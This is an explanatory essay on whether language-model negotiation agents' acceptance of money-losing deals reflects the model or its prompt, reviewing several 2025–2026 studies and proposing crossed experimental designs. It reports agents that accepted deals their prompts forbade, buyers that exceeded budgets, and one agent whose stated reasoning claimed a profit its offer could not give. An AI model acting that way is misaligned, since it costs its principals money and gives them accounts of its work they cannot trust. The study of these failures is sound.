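# Whether language-model agents' economic decisions are stable across prompt framings

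## What would make accepting a loss a property of the model?

A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, that acts on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. In commerce, it may ask for quotes, make offers and accept them. The other side of the deal, whether a person, a program or another agent, is the counterparty. Such agents already do some ordinary trading. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) cite Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Project Deal, a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic had agents buy and sell its employees' belongings without a human in the inner loop.

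A principal steers an agent mainly through the system prompt, the instructions the agent receives before it starts work. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical one in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. It contained the agent's role, its price limit, the formula for its gain, a description of the item and the tools it could use. It also included a ban on deals with a negative gain and advice on tactics, such as opening with an aggressive offer.

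Agents sometimes accept deals that cost their principals money. A principal who discovers this will want to know whether to replace the model or rewrite the prompt. One bad deal is not enough to decide, because nobody observes a model without a prompt.

### Gains, losses and the outside option

Suppose a seller can supply an item at cost c and a buyer values it at v. If they trade at price p, the seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p. Each side should compare that gain with its outside option, which is what it gets if it makes no deal. Negotiation courses call this the BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built from business-school exercises, measures each side's surplus as its payoff from the deal minus its BATNA.

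Suppose the price is p, the seller's cost is c, the buyer's value is v, and each side's outside option is worth o. A deal is loss-making for the seller when p − c < o, and for the buyer when v − p < o. Economists call accepting such a deal individually irrational. Each side's reservation price is the worst price at which a deal is no worse than walking away, which is c + o for the seller and v − o for the buyer.

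Experimenters often set o to zero, as Liang and Xu do and as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in the simulated price negotiations of *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The reservation prices are then the cost and the value. Outside the laboratory, o matters a good deal. A seller with a cost of $80 and another buyer ready to pay $95 has an outside option of $15, so a sale at $90 is loss-making even though it covers the cost. But if the seller has already made the item and has no other customer, the $80 is spent either way, and any positive price beats no deal. The c in the formula must therefore be a cost that the seller avoids by not selling.

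When outside options are zero and v is below c, any agreement loses money for at least one side. Bergemann and colleagues set up a third of their 600 product listings this way. These cases are useful because any agreement is evidence of a mistake, whatever the price.

### One offer under four prompts

Suppose a seller's agent has a cost of $80 and an outside option of zero, and a buyer offers $70. Accepting would lose $10, so the agent should refuse. We can then vary the prompt to see whether the agent's decision changes.

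| Prompt | What changes | Gain from accepting $70 |
|---|---|---|
| "The part costs you $80 to make. Earn as much profit as you can. No deal earns nothing." | Nothing (the original) | −$10 |
| "Your aim is the highest possible profit. Walking away earns zero, and making the part costs $80." | Words and their order | −$10 |
| The original, plus "Be friendly." | The manner asked of the agent | −$10 |
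| The original, plus "If you accept, the buyer will place a second order with an expected profit of $15." | The payoffs | +$5 |

The second prompt rewords the original without changing the goal, payoffs, options or information. If the agent refuses under the original and accepts under the rewording too regularly for chance to explain, it shows a framing effect in the usual sense, which is a different choice in response to an equivalent description.

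The instruction "be friendly" changes what the principal asks of the agent, but not what the deal is worth. An agent can decline $70 warmly, so an agent that accepts has treated a request about tone as a request about price. That may well be a serious fault, and the principal loses $10 whatever the cause. But it is a fault in interpreting an instruction, not evidence that the agent treats identical problems differently.

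The fourth prompt changes the problem. The agent loses $10 on the first order but expects to make $15 on the second, so accepting is now correct, with an expected net gain of $5. An evaluator who looked only at the first order would score this good decision as a failure. The result depends on the condition "if you accept". If the second order arrived regardless, it would add $15 to the outside option as well, and accepting would still leave the principal $10 worse off.

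Researchers differ on where rewording ends and added content begins. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of whether language models' choices match their stated preferences, lists paraphrases of a base prompt separately from "contextualized" variants. One contextualized variant reframes a medical choice that was first described in terms of people saved. By the definition used here, that change is an equivalent rewording if the numbers of people stay the same and the new wording adds no information.

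### When the wording implies a payoff

That last condition is hard to check. Suppose the prompt calls the buyer "your partner" but mentions no second order. The stated payoffs are the same, but people tend to call someone a partner when they expect to deal with them again, and an agent trained on human writing could infer that more orders may follow. If m is the profit on a later order and d is the amount by which accepting today raises the chance of getting it, accepting $70 pays whenever d × m exceeds $10. With a later profit of $40, accepting pays if it raises that chance by more than 25 percentage points.

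Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for two decades. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, proposed a stricter test than logical equivalence. Two frames are "information equivalent" when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used. They argued that answering two frames differently can be called irrational only when the frames meet this test. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, extend the argument and add that people often don't think it unreasonable to answer two frames differently, even after hearing the case against it.

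The objection that "partner" leads the agent to infer repeat business can be tested. The experimenter can add a sentence saying that the two sides will never trade again. If "partner" still raises acceptance, the inferred second order looks like a poor explanation, though the agent might have ignored the added sentence. The experimenter can also state the chance of a repeat order and vary it. An agent that weighs future profit should accept more often as the chance rises.

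*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) considered an inference of this kind. The study asked language models how much money would justify an inconvenience to the user, with sums from €0.10 to €1,000. Changing the prompt from English to another language shifted the answers more than any other alteration. The pattern of answers did not clearly fit the natural explanation, that the models inferred the local cost of living from the language. Although the study measured trade-offs between money and comfort rather than accepted losses, it shows why researchers have to check whether models make such an inference.

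### What stability requires

From here on, a tendency to accept losses counts as a stable property of a model if it persists over many runs of the same prompt and across equivalent rewordings, and if it distinguishes that model from others.

A model's tendency to accept losses persists over runs if its loss-acceptance rate, the share of loss-making offers it accepts, stays steady. Its individual answers can still vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Liang and Xu deliberately left that randomness at its common default setting. For example, a model that accepts the $70 offer in about 20 of every 100 runs, batch after batch, has a steady rate of about 20%.

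A model's rate of accepting a loss can be steady under one wording but much lower under another. Reordering the sentences might reduce it to 60 of every 100 runs, and that rate could be just as steady. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in the advice models give. It tested seven models on risky decisions, described either by what the user might gain or by what the user might lose, and repeated each condition three times. The two descriptions produced far more disagreement than the repeats did, so a tester who used only one description would have found the advice quite consistent. The average gap between gain and loss descriptions stayed the same when conversational paraphrases replaced the fixed templates, so the models' susceptibility to the frame may be more stable than their advice.

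A tendency can also be stable across every rewording without being specific to one model. If all models refuse the $70 offer at nearly the same rate under every phrasing, the refusal reflects the task, or perhaps language models in general. In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations where a mutually profitable price existed, all five models accepted losses less than 1% of the time, too rarely for the differences between them to mean much.

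A buyer of these systems is most likely to be misled by a difference between models that depends on the prompt. Suppose model A accepts 40% of losing offers under one wording and model B accepts 10%, and under an equivalent wording the figures swap. A test using either wording alone would show a clear difference between the models, but the ranking would not hold in general. This is a model-by-prompt interaction, meaning that the same change of prompt affects different models differently. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on logically equivalent prompts about a vote that set individual against group interest, with 20 trials per prompt, and found that susceptibility to the framing varied drastically between model families. Although the study used votes rather than deals, nothing about deals makes the same pattern unlikely. Liang and Xu suitably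 describe the bargaining shares they measured as "behavior under a common prompting regime", not as estimates of what a model does apart from any prompt. Estimating how much of the variation comes from the model, the prompt and their interaction requires an experiment that varies both the model and the prompt.

Accepting losses can be a property of a model that still follows instructions. A model might accept 20% of losing offers under every neutral phrasing, 35% when told to be friendly and 2% when told never to sell below cost. Its default, or what it does without instructions on the matter, is stable at 20%, and it also responds to instructions. A principal should want both, since a model that kept accepting 20% after an explicit ban would be harder to manage. Liang and Xu found roughly this pattern in how models divided profit. Stating each side's patience in the prompt changed the split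 more than anything else they varied, yet the order of the model providers, from those whose models favoured the seller to those whose models favoured the buyer, held when they removed that information. However, removing it changes the payoffs, so the comparison doesn't test equivalent wordings, and the results concern shares of a gain, not losses.

### Why an agent might accept anyway

An accepted loss can come from miscalculation, from a preference for agreement, or from obedience to the prompt.

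Miscalculation looks far-fetched in the $80 example, since the sum is 70 minus 80. It is more plausible in Liang and Xu's contracts, where buyers chose an order quantity before knowing demand and the retail price was $60 per unit. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10. A buyer who orders 80 units might expect revenue of 60 × 80 = $4,800. But sales can fall below 80 and can't exceed it, so expected sales are about 76 units and expected revenue is about $4,560. An agent that misses this will pay $4,700, expecting a profit, and lose around $140 on average. The seller in the same deal only has to multiply the quantity by the unit cost and compare the result with the payment.

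However, poor arithmetic does not always lead to bad deals. Zhu and colleagues measure the two separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored only 5.4% on computational accuracy but respected its outside option 97.8% of the time. Many deals have enough margin that a calculation error does no harm. The researchers had also screened candidate models for the ability to walk away from hopeless negotiations, which probably inflates the 97.8% figure.

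An agent has a preference for agreement, in the sense used here, if it accepts a losing deal even when it has the correct calculation in front of it. The term describes the agent's choices, not what it wants. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "deal-closing bias" as one plausible reading of the remaining violations, and Bergemann and colleagues show how training could produce one. They first trained two small models to imitate recorded negotiations, then trained them further by reward. One part of the reward was positive for a profitable deal and zero for either walking away or accepting a loss, so it did not favour walking away over a loss. When the smaller model acted as seller and no profitable deal existed, it accepted losses less often after the imitation stage and more often again after the reward stage. The prompt template was the same throughout, so the change came from the model. The larger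 model hardly accepted such losses at any stage, so this kind of training may produce the bias but does not always do so.

An agent can accept a loss by following its instructions or by breaking them. An agent told to "keep the customer happy", with no mention of a floor price, may accept $70 because it is doing what it was asked. If the prompt forbids deals at a loss, accepting one is disobedience. Liang and Xu, whose prompts contained such a ban, list miscalculation, a failed check against the rule and plain noncompliance as possible channels. They call these operationally equivalent because each ends in a contract that the principal told the agent to reject. The financial result is the same, but different causes need different fixes. A calculator would correct miscalculation but not a preference for agreement, and it would be irrelevant if the prompt asked for the concession.

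The practical way to tell them apart is to supply what the agent might be missing and see whether the loss remains. Zhang and colleagues do this for bargaining profits. They run the same negotiation with the agent guessing the counterparty's situation, then with the correct probabilities supplied, then with the truth revealed. They attribute any remaining shortfall to the agent's control of its own actions. For the $70 offer, the equivalent step is to add "accepting this offer loses $10" to the prompt. If the agent stops accepting, miscalculation is the likely cause. If it still accepts, the next step is to remove any instruction that might encourage a deal. An agent that accepts even then has a preference for agreement, at least under that wording.

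## How often do agents accept losing deals, and why?

The strongest models tested in 2026 almost never closed a losing deal in simulated negotiations. Older and smaller models did so more often, and over a third of one such model's agreements lost money for one side. Most of these figures come from three studies that count different things, which affects how the losses can be explained.

### Contracts with uncertain demand

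Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They sorted the models into a flagship tier (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max), a mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B) and a baseline tier of older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B).

In each negotiation of the main experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity, q, and a total payment, T. Average demand is either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The two sides take turns making offers, each with a short message, for up to ten rounds. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

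The prompt gives each side's profit formula and tells the agent that it "cannot accept" a negative profit. Liang and Xu left out the worst payment each agent could accept without a loss, to test whether agents would keep to their limits without that help. A seller only has to check that T − 30q is not negative, while a buyer also has to allow for unsold stock. Ignoring unsold stock is riskier when demand is low. On an order equal to average demand, a buyer breaks even at about $57 a unit when demand is high and about $54 when it is low, but a buyer that expected to sell everything would calculate $60 in both cases.

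In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained against a copy of itself 240 times. Of the 2,160 negotiations, 2,136 ended in agreement, and in 138 of those agreements one side could expect to lose money. Such deals made up 19.2% of agreements for baseline models, 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for flagships.

The share of losing deals in the baseline varied widely by model. It was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. All the mid-tier losses came from Qwen3-32B, at 1.7%, and the other five models had none. Buyers lost money in 109 cases and sellers in 29, as would be expected if the buyers' harder calculation causes more mistakes. Buyers with low demand lost money in 6.3% of agreements, compared with 3.9% for buyers with high demand.

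### What the 19.2% counts

Liang and Xu's summary describes the 19.2% as a share of negotiations, but it is a share of completed agreements. The difference is small, because baseline models agreed 96.8% of the time. A bigger problem is that neither share measures how often agents accept losing offers. To calculate that, we would need to know how many losing offers each agent received, including the ones it turned down.

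Two agents can make the same number of losing deals but have different loss-acceptance rates. Suppose each makes 19 losing deals in 100 negotiations, but one received 20 losing offers and the other received 190. The first accepted 95% of its losing offers, and the second accepted 10%.

When a model bargains against itself, it writes the offers it judges. A flagship's 0.0% might therefore arise partly because its counterparty rarely asks for a losing price, and not only because the agent refuses one. Liang and Xu found a small hint of this when they had the three flagships negotiate with one another 1,440 times. Three negotiations ended in losing deals, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller, although it had produced none in 240 negotiations against itself. Three deals in 480 sales are too few to establish a difference, but they are a reason not to treat the zero as a fixed property of the model.

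Sometimes the agent that loses money proposed the deal itself. In one case that Liang and Xu describe, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, which gave it an expected loss of about $239. In another, a seller offered 45 units for $900 when they cost $1,350 to make. The prompt prohibited accepting a loss but not proposing one, though an agent told to maximize its gain should do neither.

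Finally, some of the recorded losses could be misreadings, because a language model extracted the agreed terms from each conversation. Liang and Xu checked a sample of 300 negotiations with a second model from another company. In the 276 that both models confirmed as deals, they agreed on every quantity and all but one payment. The researchers also searched the whole set and corrected four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had written a price per unit instead of the total payment. Extraction errors are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 19.2%.

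### Does more reasoning prevent losses?

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B accepted about 127 of the 138 losing deals. They are the only two of the nine models that aren't reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They are also the oldest in the set, and Liang and Xu acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of reasoning on losses from the effect of other improvements in newer models.

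They also tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with 240 negotiations at each level, but the results don't show whether more reasoning reduces losing deals. More effort led to faster agreement, in an average of 2.95 rounds at low effort, 2.68 at medium and 2.53 at high. It had no statistically significant effect on the total profit from the contracts or how the two sides divided it, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The published results don't give loss rates by effort level. GPT-5.2 had no losing deals at medium effort, so raising it further could not have reduced them. A useful test would vary the reasoning effort of a model that often loses money.

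The reply format may have caused some of the losses. Liang and Xu's template asked for the decision first and the agent's private reasoning afterwards. Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, GPT-4o-mini would have given its offer or acceptance before writing out any calculation, if it followed the template. A reasoning model could do the calculation beforehand. Swapping the two fields would test the effect of the format while leaving the goal, payoffs, options and information unchanged. If the losses then fell sharply, the template would be part of the cause.

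The order of the fields also affects how we should read the agents' explanations. The buyer that offered $2,400 for 40 units wrote that this "allows for a small profit margin that meets my requirements". Even if all 40 units sold at $60, they would bring in exactly $2,400 and leave no profit, so forgetting about unsold stock doesn't explain the claim. If the agent wrote the explanation after the offer, it may be a justification of the offer rather than a record of a miscalculation.

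Liang and Xu also compared models of different sizes within Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One side lost money in 5.4% of agreements with the 14-billion-parameter model, 1.7% with the 32-billion-parameter model and none with the larger Qwen3-Max. Size alone can't explain how often this happens, because the rate was 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, an earlier-generation model with about as many parameters as the smallest of these three.

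### Episodes in which every deal loses

A cleaner way to look for accepted losses is to ensure that only the agent under test can lose. Zhang and colleagues do this in TERMS-Bench, their set of simulated price negotiations. The counterparty is a program that sets its prices and makes its decisions by fixed rules, and a language model only puts its messages into words. Each agent receives its reservation price as a firm limit, and both sides' outside options are worth zero.

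Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents in 1,800 episodes each, fixing the random draws in advance so that every agent faced the same situations. In 600 of these episodes, no price suited both sides. Suppose the agent is a seller that needs at least $105, and the buyer is a program that never pays more than its limit of $95. If they agree on a price, the agent loses at least $10. In general, any deal in these episodes costs the agent at least the gap between the two limits, whether it is buying or selling.

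This removes two difficulties with the 19.2%, because the loser is always the agent under test and every price the counterparty offers in these episodes is a losing one. The false-agreement rate, the share of no-deal episodes that end in a deal, is therefore closer to a loss-acceptance rate, although it still counts episodes rather than offers.

Twelve of the 13 agents had a false-agreement rate of zero: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-IT, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.20, Kimi-K2.6, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3.6-Plus had a rate of 0.17%, or one episode in 600. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 11 of the models, using price ranges taken from the Amazon price histories of 831 products, and found no false agreements.

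Finding no false agreements in 600 episodes is good evidence that the true rate under these conditions is below about 0.5%. But the conditions were favourable, because Zhang and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting where a model had one and turned off the usual randomness in the models' word choice. A score of zero also doesn't prove that an agent recognized a hopeless negotiation, since the episode could end because the counterparty walked away or the rounds ran out. Three simple programs that conceded a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit also scored zero, because such a rule can never go past the limit.

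Some agents came closer to a loss than these rates show. Zhang and colleagues counted episodes with a serious rule violation, meaning an offer beyond the agent's own limit, a price outside the permitted range or an invalid action. The rate was 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.50% for Grok 4.20, 1.33% for GLM-5.1, 0.61% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and at most 0.06% for the others. They note that GLM-5.1 in particular made offers beyond its limit in episodes that ended without a deal. Such an offer may do no harm in the simulation. If the seller with a limit of $105 offers to sell at $100, the buyer with a limit of $95 still refuses. But a buyer willing to pay $100 would have accepted, and the seller's principal would have lost $5.

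Zhang and colleagues also report results by model for tests in which they told agents first the correct probabilities for the counterparty's hidden type (its reservation price, urgency and general stance), and then the type itself. They measured how far each agent fell short of a reference strategy computed from the simulation's full rules, and divided that shortfall into the parts due to poor inference, remaining uncertainty and poor use of correct information.

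For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the shortfall remained after it learned the counterparty's type, so not knowing the type explained little of it. For Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, while learning the actual type closed 130%, because the agent then did better than the reference strategy, which relied on a simplified grid of possibilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounted for 18% of the gap, uncertainty for 53%, and use of the information for 29%.

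These figures measure the profit agents missed, not losses they accepted. They also can't distinguish miscalculation from a preference for agreement. If an agent knows the counterparty's limit and still does badly, Zhang and colleagues' method would classify this as poor use of information, whether the agent made an arithmetic mistake or conceded too readily.

### Below cost and over budget

Results for older models look worse. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *PieArena*, had agents haggle over real vehicles, electronics and homes. They tested nine models as both buyer and seller, in every pairing. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller also knew the wholesale cost, and the prompt told it to reject any price below that. The buyer knew its budget and was told to reject any price above it. The team varied the budget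 from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost.

| Model | Sales below wholesale cost (%) | Purchases over budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.31 | 2.98 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 2.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.79 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.14 | 4.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.91 | 11.76 |

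Only the first column measures losses. A seller that accepts less than its wholesale cost loses money if it could have avoided that cost by not selling. A buyer that exceeds its budget disobeys its principal, but the purchase loses money only if the price is more than the item is worth to the principal, which the study did not specify. GPT-4o determined when a buyer had accepted and what the final price was, so its mistakes could have changed the figures in either column.

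The rates of overspending and below-cost sales depended heavily on the buyer's budget. No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. The lowest budget was below the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both sides. For an item with a wholesale cost of $700, for example, the buyer had $560, so a sale at $600 would exceed the buyer's budget and lose the seller money. Most sellers went below cost more often at this budget than at any other, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate reached almost 18.5%. The reasoning model o4-mini sometimes sold below cost at this budget but never did at the others.

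Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with the highest budget, 120% of the retail price, sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations they examined, this often happened after the buyer revealed its budget and the seller raised its price to match. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models all overpaid to some degree. The researchers didn't count these purchases as losses. But if the principal could have bought the same item elsewhere at retail, that was its outside option, and paying more was a loss by the definition used here.

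### Did the agents miscalculate?

Losses fall from weaker to stronger models, which suggests that better arithmetic helps. But stronger models also tend to follow instructions better, and the prompts in all three studies set a limit for the agent. We can't tell from the trend alone whether the weaker models failed to recognize the loss or failed to obey the limit.

GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence because all three studies tested it, on tasks of varying difficulty. One task was a commercial version of TERMS-Bench in which a merchant buys a batch of goods to resell. If the merchant buys n units at price p, its profit is n × (v − p − c) − h, where v is the resale value per unit, c is the fulfillment cost per unit and h is a fixed overhead. If n is 20, v is $12, c is $2 and h is $30, the merchant breaks even at $8.50 a unit. An agent that left out the overhead would accept a price of $9.50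 and lose $20 on the batch.

| Task for GPT-4o-mini | What it takes to notice a loss | Deals in which it lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu, as buyer | Estimate sales under uncertain demand, then subtract the payment | 33.9% of agreements |
| Zhang and colleagues, as merchant | Combine resale value, costs, overhead and batch size | 32.6% of closed deals |
| Liang and Xu, as seller | Multiply the quantity by the unit cost | About 2.3% of agreements |
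| Zhu and colleagues, as seller | Compare the price with the wholesale cost | 1.79% |
| Zhang and colleagues, no-deal episodes | Compare the price with a stated limit | 0 of 600 episodes |

GPT-4o-mini's losing deals seem much more likely to come from miscalculation than from a preference for agreement. If anything, the model was too reluctant to agree. In the TERMS-Bench episodes where a profitable deal was possible, it reached one only 52.2% of the time, while the other twelve agents all did so at least 95% of the time. It also had the lowest agreement rate in Liang and Xu's main experiment, at 90.8%, and Zhu and colleagues found that it completed few sales but earned a high margin on them. In the merchant task, it walked away from 66% of the scenarios and still lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

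The comparison is rough because the studies differed in their counterparties, prompts, formats and the difficulty of the arithmetic, and because the last column mixes different denominators. The merchant figure includes only deals with negative profits, but the merchant's outside option wasn't always zero, so the figure may miss some deals that left the merchant worse off than making no deal.

Liang and Xu cite a study that gives some support to the idea that working out the limit is the difficult part. Chen and Huang (2026) had language-model suppliers bargain with human retailers and found that the suppliers needed guidance on their reservation profit to behave stably.

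Liang and Xu's own test with a higher retail price is harder to interpret because the result fits both explanations. When they raised the price from $60 to $120, the share of GPT-4o-mini's agreements that lost money for one side fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. On an order of 40 units with low demand, the range of unit prices that suits both sides grew from about $24 wide to about $78. An error of a few dollars was then less likely to turn a good deal into a bad one. But a wider range also means that fewer of the prices offered are losing ones, so an agent with a preference for agreement would accept fewer losing deals too.

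### Were they too generous, or too keen to agree?

A preference for fairness does not easily explain why sellers accept losing deals, but generosity could. Take the $70 offer for a part that costs $80, and suppose the buyer values the part at $100. If they trade, the seller loses $10 and the buyer gains $30. If the seller refuses, both get zero, so a seller that cared about equal outcomes would have an extra reason to refuse. A generous seller that gives the buyer's gain a weight w relative to its own would accept when 30w exceeds 10, or when w is more than one third.

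When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself in Liang and Xu's study, sellers made an average profit of about $131 and buyers made about $1,405. Sellers gave up most of the gain on average, but neither side lost money in any of the 240 negotiations. The ban on losses may have kept sellers from going below cost, or buyers may never have asked them to.

Agents' talk of fairness is poor evidence of whether fairness motivates them. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare the agents' public messages with their private notes. It labelled 56.5% of 13,023 turns as public appeals to fairness accompanied by purely self-interested private reasoning. No human annotators validated the labels, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

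The evidence for a preference for agreement is stronger. Liang and Xu cite Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found that language-model agents were more oriented towards agreement than people were. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the two ends of the budget range. Since a cheaper deal was often available, these buyers failed to bargain rather than accepted a loss, but their behaviour does look like a preference for reaching a deal.

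The counterparty's tone also affects concessions. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparties whose messages revealed their mood and stance with counterparties that followed the same pricing rules but revealed little. All 13 agents captured less of the available gain from the more revealing counterparties. The difference ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was statistically clear for nine agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them. But the same agents almost never agreed to a loss in the no-deal episodes. Their sensitivity to tone seems to reduce their profit without leading them to accept deals beyond an explicit numerical limit.

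The older Qwen models seem most likely to have a preference that leads to losses. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, Qwen2.5-14B accounted for about 24 of the 29 cases in which the seller lost money, and it could have detected those losses with a single multiplication. In Zhu and colleagues' study, sellers only had to compare two numbers, yet Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost more often than any other model. Both Qwen2.5 models in that study closed many deals at thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini closed fewer deals at wider margins.

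Sellers also lost money more often when the buyer had less to spend. In Liang and Xu's experiment, they lost money in 2.6% of agreements with low-demand buyers and 0.1% of agreements with high-demand buyers. Zhu and colleagues' sellers likewise gave way most often to the buyers with the smallest budgets. Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain either result, because the seller's sum is equally easy whatever the buyer can spend. Sellers giving in to hard-pressed buyers could explain both. But buyers with less to spend probably also make more offers below cost, so a seller that accepted such offers at a constant rate would still end up with more losing deals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the losing offers each seller refused.

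The Qwen2.5 models may still have disobeyed the limit simply because they lost track of it in a long conversation, without any bias toward making a deal. If GPT-4o-mini's losses come from calculation errors, a notice stating the loss beside each offer should remove most of them. Qwen2.5-14B already had an easy sum to do as a seller, so the notice should help it less if it is biased toward agreeing, and more if it simply failed to check for a loss.

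## How can an experiment separate the model from the prompt?

An experimenter can separate a model's tendencies from the effects of its prompt by varying both and testing every model under every prompt. Many negotiation studies vary only one. In the main experiment by Liang and Xu, all nine models used the same two templates, one for buyers and one for sellers. The differences in how often the models made losing deals were therefore measured only under those templates, and the experiment could not show whether another wording would have erased or reversed the difference between two models.

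In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the prompt. They ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Because the agents used the same model and faced the same field of opponents, any differences between them beyond chance came from the prompts.

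However, we can't tell from the competition whether other models would respond to those prompts in the same way. Others may not, because the organizers chose GPT-4o-mini after pilot tests in which it followed instructions more faithfully than other OpenAI models. A prompt probably has less effect on a model that follows it less closely. The contestants also wrote different strategies into their prompts, so the study compared different instructions rather than rewordings of the same instructions. It scored agents on measures such as the value they claimed, not on the losses they accepted.

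Combining a study of several models under one prompt with a study of one model under several prompts doesn't separate the model's effect from the prompt's. Suppose the first study finds that model A accepts more losing offers than model B, and the second finds that a new prompt raises A's rate by 10 percentage points. We still don't know B's rate under the new prompt, which could be 40 points higher than under the original.

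### Every model under every prompt

A crossed design fills in the missing combinations. For the seller's agent, with a cost of $80 and an outside option of zero, the experimenter first fixes a list of losing offers, such as $79, $70 and $50, and adds a few above $80. The profitable offers catch an agent that refuses everything, which would otherwise get a perfect score for avoiding losses. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can behave identically under every description of a game because it ignores the game, so consistency alone is not an adequate test either.

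The experimenter then writes several equivalent rewordings of the prompt and gives every offer to every model under every wording. Each pairing of a model with a wording is a cell, and the experimenter runs each cell many times, in a new conversation each time. With only one run per cell, the experimenter can't tell whether an unusual answer reflects one model's reaction to one wording or chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how large a benchmark needs to be, used three runs per cell for this reason.

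Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran every combination of 12 models and 10 prompts 100 times. Their task was creative rather than economic, asking models to think up uses for a plastic bottle. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used a task closer to economic decisions, giving 20 models choices between risky options. They varied the order of the options, whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they requested. They ran each condition ten times and found that 50 runs made little qualitative difference. Ten runs can reveal a large effect, but at an acceptance rate of 20%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

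### Splitting up the variation

Researchers can analyse a crossed experiment by writing each result as a sum:

y = mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + run-to-run noise

For a losing offer, y is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The mean is the average over all runs. The model term is the difference between one model's average and that mean, and the prompt term is the same difference for one prompt. The interaction is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the mean and these two terms. Noise is the difference between a single run and its cell's average.

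Suppose three models face the same losing offers under three equivalent prompts, with 100 runs per cell. The loss-acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Model C | 20% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row shows an average of 20% for every prompt, so the average effect of the prompt is zero. But the wording still affects individual models. Model C accepts no losing offers under prompt 2, while under prompt 3 it accepts twice as many as model A.

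We measure each source's contribution by squaring its effect in each of the nine cells and adding up the squares. Model A is 10 points above the overall mean, model B is 10 points below it and model C is level with it, each in three cells, so the squares for the model add up to 3 × (100 + 100 + 0) = 600. The interactions are 0, +10 and −10 points for model A, the same for model B, and 0, −20 and +20 for model C, and their squares add up to 1,200. The total is 1,800, so the model accounts for a third of the variation between cells, the interaction for two thirds and the prompt on its own for none.

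Chance is very unlikely to explain an interaction this large. The standard error of a rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 4 points for a rate of 20% over 100 runs. Noise of this size would add only about 56 to the interaction's sum of squares. With ten runs per cell, noise would add about 560, and the result would be much less convincing.

The model's share of the variation depends on the unit of analysis. In the same experiment, it is 33% for cell averages but 4.2% for single decisions. Each decision is a yes or a no, so most of the variation between the 900 decisions is noise (87.5%). The interaction accounts for the other 8.3%.

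Some studies combine noise with the effect of the prompt, which makes the prompt look more important than it is. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how small changes to questions affect models' scores, separates the two in its full formula but not in its main analysis. It therefore describes the share it attributes to the prompt as an upper bound.

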